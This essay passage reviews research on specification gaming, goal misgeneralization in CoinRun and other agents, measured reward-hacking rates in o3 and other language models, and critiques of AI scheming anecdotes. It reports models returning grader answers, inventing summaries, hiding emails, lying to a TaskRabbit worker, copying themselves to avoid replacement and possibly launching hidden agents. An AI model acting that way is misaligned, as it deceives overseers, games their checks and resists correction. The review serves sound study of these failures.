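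Branwen nearly acknowledges this in remarking that reinforcement learning rewards agents for doing the right thing, but not for doing it for the right reasons. So which fault is worse depends on the kind of system that has it. A classifier with a wrong concept will probably do less damage than a capable agent with a wrong objective, but there's no general reason to expect a capable agent with a wrong concept to do less damage too. DeepMind was sensible to keep a separate list of such cases, since they need different remedies.

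### What a list leaves out

People submit cases because they are funny or surprising. Lehman and colleagues acknowledge this by calling their 32 stories a "greatest hits" collection. Ordinary failures, in which an agent exploits its reward in a dull way or just performs poorly, are unlikely to be included. Many good cases are missing too because, according to the same researchers, people in their field usually treat such results as a nuisance, fix the bug, and publish only the experiment that finally worked. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers to find out how often such surprises occur.

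Nobody can calculate a rate from these lists, or from Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's, because they don't count the systems that worked. Krakovna and colleagues write that "these behaviours are common" and report that they have collected around 60 examples. They may be right, but a list of examples can't establish that. Nor can it establish Branwen's claim that badly chosen objectives are far more common than serious bias in data. To get a rate, researchers have to give many systems the same opportunity to game a specification and count how many do. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) did this with current language models.

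The lists draw on one another, so adding them together would exaggerate the evidence. In the copy of Krakovna's spreadsheet, 14 of the 62 entries come from the digital evolution paper and 10 credit Branwen. The boat, bicycle and paused Tetris examples each describe a single incident but appear on more than one list.

Most of the 62 cases also come from toy settings. About two in five are from games, and most of the others involve simulated creatures or robots. Only about half a dozen involve physical hardware. In nearly all the cases, the worst consequence was a wasted experiment.

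Krakovna and colleagues reply that exploiting a simulator bug is more relevant to the real world than it seems, because the designer has made a false assumption about the environment, which can happen anywhere. The designer of a traffic management system, for example, might wrongly assume that the road network's software has no security holes. The argument is reasonable, but the traffic example is hypothetical, and the lists contain few practical cases that could replace it.

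One of the best examples is a forum comment on Armstrong's thread about a program that drew up school timetables. Its users wanted to minimize students' trips between two buildings a kilometer apart. They entered the distances between rooms but forgot the cafeteria, which the program treated as zero meters from everywhere. A student could then go from one building to the other through the cafeteria for a total distance of zero, so the program produced a timetable with no trips at all. The commenter says that they noticed soon enough. A good list would include more ordinary, practical failures like this one, but the comment is the only source for it.

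The list has even less on the systems that most people now mean by AI. Only one of its 62 entries involves a model that generates text. In that case, OpenAI researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the reward while changing their code in 2019, and the model learned to write fluent obscenities.

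## Experiments and measurements on agents that pursue the wrong goal

The tank network could only label pictures, but an agent that learns the wrong idea of what earns a reward will act on that idea. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) presented the first experiments that deliberately produced this fault. The best known uses a simple video game called CoinRun.

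### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing one route. Langosco and colleagues trained their agent on 100,000 levels, with 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. This reward was correct, because they wanted the agent to get the coin. But in every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall, so going right earned the same reward as going for the coin.

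The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a *CoinRun* agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.50%, because the coin is often in the way. With that many levels, the difference of 3.63 percentage points is far too large to be luck, but the researchers thought it plausible that the trained agent was simply better at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent ran past the coin and kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

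Langosco and colleagues also varied how often the coin moved during training. Placing it randomly in 2% of the levels, about 2,000 out of 100,000, greatly reduced the failure, and more variation reduced it further. Shah and colleagues also found that this remedy worked on CoinRun. In the tank story, adding photographs of tanks on sunny days and empty forest on cloudy days would have served the same purpose.

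The remedy took effect more slowly in a second game, in which a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the top right corner, the agent learned to go to that corner. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese placed at random in a region around the corner, making the region larger each time. The agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, even though it no longer perfectly predicted where the cheese was.

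Armstrong and colleagues used a different remedy, similar to the ambiguity detector that MIRI's researchers had proposed. Their program compared its training levels with 50 new ones and produced two hypotheses about the reward, that it was for reaching the coin or for reaching the right side of the level. A person could look at an example of each and choose. With that one answer and some further training, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. The method is proprietary, and the paper is partly an advertisement for it. The paper also lists the tank classifier next to a real accident with a self-driving car, and it cites Fraser's page in a footnote without warning that the story may be false.

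The researchers describe the agent as having learned to "go right," but "go to the wall" would explain the same behavior. To find out which was correct, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time.

The agent's training method uses two networks, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were highest near the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them. Although both networks were trained on the same correct reward, the actor had learned to go right and the critic had learned to value the wall.

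The paper's formal definition separates this fault from plain incompetence. Let τ be the path an agent takes in new conditions. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent earns little reward there and, on average,

p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ).

Here p_agent(τ) is the probability of that path averaged over many programs that each head for some goal, and p_device(τ) is its probability averaged over programs that react by fixed habit. The researchers tried this on paths they constructed in a small grid. The calculated probability that a goal-seeker had made the path was above 99.9% for paths that led efficiently to where the goal used to be, and 7% for paths that mostly wandered. The calculation takes too much computation for a game like CoinRun, so the evidence for a goal there is the agent's behavior and tests like the one with the wall.

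### What is left of Hibbard's objection

In 2006 Hibbard argued that the army's network failed because it lacked intelligence, and that its failure was therefore not evidence about reinforcement learning. The CoinRun agent is a reinforcement learner that plays well but pursues the wrong goal, which is enough to show that the analogy between the army's network and reinforcement learners can hold.

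A more capable agent would not necessarily pursue the right goal. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) explain in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that some agents plan with one model of how the world works and another of what earns reward. Improving the first model makes the agent less likely to blunder, but if the second is wrong, the agent plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

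Hibbard had a stronger point when he said that reinforcement learning covers many algorithms. The main experiments by Langosco and colleagues all used just one of them, and adding a little variety to the training levels made the agent much less likely to pursue the wrong goal. Hibbard's revised plan also had the AI keep learning, whereas the CoinRun agent received no reward information once the coin had moved.

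Shah and colleagues describe an agent whose task was to visit colored spheres in the right order. During training it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner. When the researchers gave it a partner that always went in a wrong order, the agent followed that one too. It was penalized repeatedly and did far worse than a program that moved at random, even though it received its past rewards as an input and so had the information it needed to notice the mistake. Nobody designed the training to produce this result, which makes it better evidence than CoinRun that the fault can arise by accident.

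Another of their agents learned continuously and earned reward by chopping down trees. The more trees were left, the faster new ones grew. While the agent was still bad at chopping, getting better at it always increased its reward. Once it was good at chopping, it usually cleared the whole forest and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some trees standing. When the researchers changed the rules so that an empty forest never grew back, the agent cut down every tree and could earn no more reward.

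This is the best answer to Hibbard's revised plan. An agent that keeps learning can correct a wrong goal, but only if its mistake leaves it something to learn from. The forest is also a small, real example of the premise that an AI changes its own conditions.

None of these agents resists correction, and their simple worlds give them no way to do so. Yudkowsky's reply to Hibbard also requires that a system can tell two things apart and still value the wrong one, and CoinRun doesn't settle whether that happens. The agent's critic gave a scene about the same value with or without the coin, so the agent may never have learned to pay attention to coins.

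These experiments don't measure how likely an agent is to pursue the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to show this fault. They suggest testing an agent by changing features that never varied in training, and counting how many of the changes make it pursue a different goal. Such a count would be much more useful than another example.

### Models that can describe what their makers want

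Shah and colleagues also found a mild case in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They showed it ten dialogues in which the computer asks for the values of two unknowns and then works out a sum. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model asked "What's 6?" before answering, apparently because it had learned to ask at least one question.

It is harder to tell whether a commercial model's reward was right. Shah and colleagues considered InstructGPT, which gave advice on shoplifting although OpenAI had trained it to be harmless. It may have learned to be informative whatever the question. But OpenAI had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first, so the ratings may have favored such advice. For this reason, researchers have mostly measured reward hacking in language models, which is easier to recognize.

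METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published some of the first detailed figures on how often models cheat in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). It examined o3, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on two sets of tasks. On HCAST, which is mostly software tasks, o3 tried to cheat in 0.7% of runs. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, cheating was more than 43 times as common, which implies a rate of at least 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 cheated in every run. In one case, METR asked o3 to write a fast program, and o3 wrote one that returned the answer the grader had already calculated.

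The difference between 0.7% and 30% shows that a single rate is hard to interpret without a description of the tasks. METR suggests that the model may cheat more on the RE-Bench tasks because it can read the entire scoring function. Those tasks may also be harder, and the software around the model was different.

METR used two methods to find the cheating. On RE-Bench, staff looked for impossibly high scores, then read every run in the three groups of tasks where they had found cheats. HCAST scores can't exceed 1, so another language model flagged suspicious runs for people to review. To compare the methods, METR tried both on RE-Bench runs by an older model. Two cheats turned up with both methods, two more with only the language model, and one with only the high-score check. If the methods miss cheats independently, we can estimate the true number as

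4 × 3 / 2 = 6,

where 4 and 3 are the numbers each method found and 2 is the overlap. So each method alone missed between a third and a half of the cheating. This is a tiny sample, and a cheat that looks like honest work could escape both methods.

After one of o3's cheats, METR also asked it 10 times whether its plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that it had done what the user wanted. METR contrasts o3 with the boat that circled for targets, which had no general knowledge of what people meant by a race.

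This result is directly relevant to the exchange between Hibbard and Yudkowsky because it shows that a system can classify an action as its makers would and take the action anyway. The evidence is imperfect, since an answer given afterwards doesn't prove that the same judgment played any part in the plan, and METR allows that a model might treat such tasks as a game in which odd solutions are welcome. Still, the result is much closer to the smiley-face argument than the tank story's cloud-detecting network is.

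Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference on the one task where METR tried it. In a version that presented the work as helping scientists, with real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts (95% confidence interval about 48% to 85%). METR adds that the situation probably looked obviously contrived to o3. Human participants could earn money for high scores on METR's tasks, yet METR knew of only one who had cheated in a comparable way. Participants also had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally used them.

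o3 received no reward for its scores in these tests. METR takes the cheating as a sign that similar behavior was rewarded in training and carried over. If so, the cheating reflects both a flawed training reward and the model's generalization from it to tasks where nobody was rewarding it.

### Does training make it worse?

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested this idea with a wider range of tasks. They gave several companies' models eight settings in which an unintended action would score well:

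| Setting | What counted as gaming the specification |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Withholding the link for rating the conversation more often from hostile customers than from friendly ones |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a rival email assistant more often than one that recommends a rival Slack assistant |
| Data entry | Inventing a summary of an article whose file is empty |
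| Sales | Reaching a quota by recording an invalid sale |
| Coding, easy and hard (two settings) | Passing every test, including one that expects a wrong answer |
| Multiple choice: score | Choosing a wrong answer after learning that the grader favors it |
| Multiple choice: action | Choosing a harmful action linked to a high reward |

All the leading models gamed their tasks at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often.

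The researchers compared four pairs of openly available models to study the effect of training. The second model in each pair was a version of the first with extra reinforcement learning, mostly on problems whose answers a computer can check. The second model gamed more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. DeepSeek R1, for instance, gamed 56% more often than DeepSeek V3. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others.

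This is good evidence that such training contributes to the problem, since it compares each model with its own predecessor. Some of the increase may be due to the later models' greater ability. The earlier models had more trouble making progress in the complicated settings, and a model has to be able to do at least part of the data-entry task before it can cheat at it.

Letting a model give up, or telling it not to exploit a particular weakness, substantially reduced the gaming but didn't eliminate it. All six models with adjustable reasoning effort gamed more at high effort than at low, although the error bars overlapped for three of them.

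Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite several studies, including one from 2025 by Anthropic's MacDiarmid and others, as evidence that rewarding a model for certain hacks can lead to more harmful behavior, including sabotage. If this holds widely, a flawed reward in a coding exercise could affect how a model behaves well outside coding.

### Figures from 2026

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR studied agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. In tasks of eight hours or more, at least 16% of the apparently successful runs involved cheating, according to URIBurner's machine-written summary of the report (2026). We can't compare this directly with o3's 0.7%, which was a share of all runs. If 16% of an agent's apparent successes involve cheating, a measured success rate of 50% drops to 42% when those runs are counted as failures.

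In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR also concluded that these agents "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a small group of agents running without human knowledge. This is closer to the premise about resisting correction than anything in CoinRun, but it is a judgment about what might happen rather than a count of actual incidents.

Another way to measure cheating is to set a problem with no honest solution, so that any passing answer must be a hack. *Reward Hacking*, a digest of Anthropic's April 2026 results, gives these rates for Claude Mythos Preview and the older Claude Opus 4.6:

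| Impossible task | Prompt | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | No warning | 37.5% | 45.0% |
| Coding | Told not to hack | 20.0% | 37.5% |
| Using a computer screen | Neutral | 13.3% | 24.0% |
| Using a computer screen | Told not to hack | 3.8% | 31.6% |

The newer model did better in every row. On the screen tasks, the warning seems to have helped Mythos Preview a lot and Opus 4.6 not at all. The coding rates are all multiples of 2.5%, so there may have been as few as 40 attempts per model, in which case the difference between 37.5% and 45.0% could easily be chance. We also can't infer much from these rates about ordinary work, in which most tasks have an honest solution.

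MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that exploits now involve more steps than they used to. It cites a study by Thaman in which 72% of hacking episodes included an explicit rationale in the model's written reasoning. These rationales make many hacks easier to catch, but someone who looked only for them would miss the other 28%.

AI companies and outside investigators now also publish reports on incidents that happen outside tests. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three named researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI and stated what the company had redacted. The case therefore has a traceable source, which the tank story lacks. A full account would also have to trace the behavior to its causes in training. METR says that could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face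 incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### Lessons from a chimp

A documented case can still mislead people. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, criticizes research on scheming, which is when an AI covertly and strategically pursues goals its makers did not intend. The paper compares this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes.

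Those experiments took place, and the researchers saw the signing firsthand. A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, which seemed to be a new phrase. But nobody had worked out how often apt combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace eventually recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. He found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs, as Clever Hans's questioner had prompted the horse. Nim's best-known long sequence was sixteen signs asking for an orange.

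Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in work on AI, starting with its use of anecdotes. In a famous one, GPT-4 decides to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to get past a test meant to keep out computers, and lies to the worker about being blind. As with the husky and the wolf, a first-hand source exists, but retellings often leave out what the researchers did. For GPT-4, a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

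Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) describes a July 2025 lecture in which the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton talked about a chatbot that copied itself to another server when researchers were going to replace it. Hinton said this showed that it "really doesn't want to be shut down." Reporters could check the transcripts because Apollo Research, which ran the test, had kept and shared them. The transcripts show that a person had given the chatbot a goal to pursue.

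The second complaint is about missing controls. In one study, researchers instructed models to give wrong answers to certain questions, and the models did. Summerfield and colleagues point out that the models may simply have been following instructions. In a study of chess, the definition of a hack included unexpected moves, so a bad move could be counted as a hack. They still accept that study's main finding, that o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games.

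They also argue that researchers often lack a clear theory of what would count as scheming, and that a menacing cover story can make an ordinary result look alarming. Suppose a model is told to recommend one dessert but has information that another is better, and it wavers between them. This is formally the same experiment as giving a model a task "at all costs" and then telling it to shut down, but nobody would call the dessert result a threat to humanity.

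Their last complaint is about descriptions such as "pretending" or "willing", which suggest that a model has beliefs and desires of its own. Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?*, raises the same concern about the agents' reasoning that OpenAI quoted after a July 2026 incident. A line in which an agent seems to have second thoughts is text that a language model produced in response to a prompt, even though it reads like a conscience at work.

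Defenders of the criticized research accept much of this, especially the need for controls when someone claims that a model is likely to misbehave. But they argue that one example can be enough for other purposes. It can show that a model is capable of something, if the behavior is too sophisticated to be an accident, and a single violation can refute the claim that a model always follows its maker's rules. They also defend words like "deceive", arguing that deception means trying to make someone believe what you don't believe yourself, so it can't be described without mentioning beliefs.

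Summerfield and colleagues anticipated the argument that anecdotes are good enough when the stakes are high. They compare an anecdote to a tennis player wrongly calling a serve out, which could be cheating or a mistake, so we need to see whether it happens again. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a single case can refute a universal claim but can't establish a tendency. On language, I think the defenders are right about deception, but when both descriptions fit the evidence, "o3 returned the grader's answer" is still better than "o3 wanted to win".

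### Which measurements meet the criticism

The CoinRun experiment meets this standard best. The researchers compared the agent with one that couldn't see the coin, varied the suspected cause, and tested a rival description of the goal. Without the comparison, a reader might have taken the 59% figure as evidence that the agent was usually trying to get the coin.

The eight settings are uneven. Customer service and email each have a proper control, because the score is the difference between two otherwise similar conditions:

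rate = max(0, a − b).

In customer service, a is the share of hostile customers who don't get the rating link, and b is the share of friendly customers who don't get it. Subtracting b from a removes ordinary forgetfulness. Replacing negative results with zero introduces a small upward bias. In a test with 100 customers of each kind, a model that forgot the link half the time with everyone would score about 3% on average instead of zero. The multiple-choice settings are weaker because, if a prompt says that the grader favors a certain wrong answer, a model that chooses it may only be following what it interprets as a request.

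METR counted runs, had people review the suspicious ones, and tried several prompts, so its figures are much stronger evidence than anecdotes. They also depend less on inferring a model's intentions than most claims about scheming do, because anyone who knows the task can check whether a program solves the problem or tampers with the scoring. Some cases are still ambiguous. In many runs of one task, o3 tried to read answers that didn't exist, and METR decided to count this as cheating. METR also described o3 as "perfectly aware", but o3's answers to a follow-up question can't establish that. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* also found o3 the most prone of five models to such behavior, but it adapted one of its four scenarios from METR's RE-Bench work and used a language model as the judge.

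Tests like these can't show how often models misbehave in ordinary use. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) tried to find out by searching conversations and screenshots posted on X. In more than 183,420 transcripts, they identified 698 incidents of scheming or related behavior between October 2025 and March 2026. None was catastrophic, but some caused harm, such as the loss of important files.

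Dividing 698 by 183,420 gives 0.4%, but this isn't the rate at which models scheme, because the researchers searched for posts about scheming and people rarely post screenshots of an assistant working normally. The trend is more informative. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing the subject rose only 1.7-fold, so growing interest probably doesn't explain the whole increase. Growing use of the agents might, but checking that would require knowing how many tasks people gave them each month, a number held by the companies that run them.
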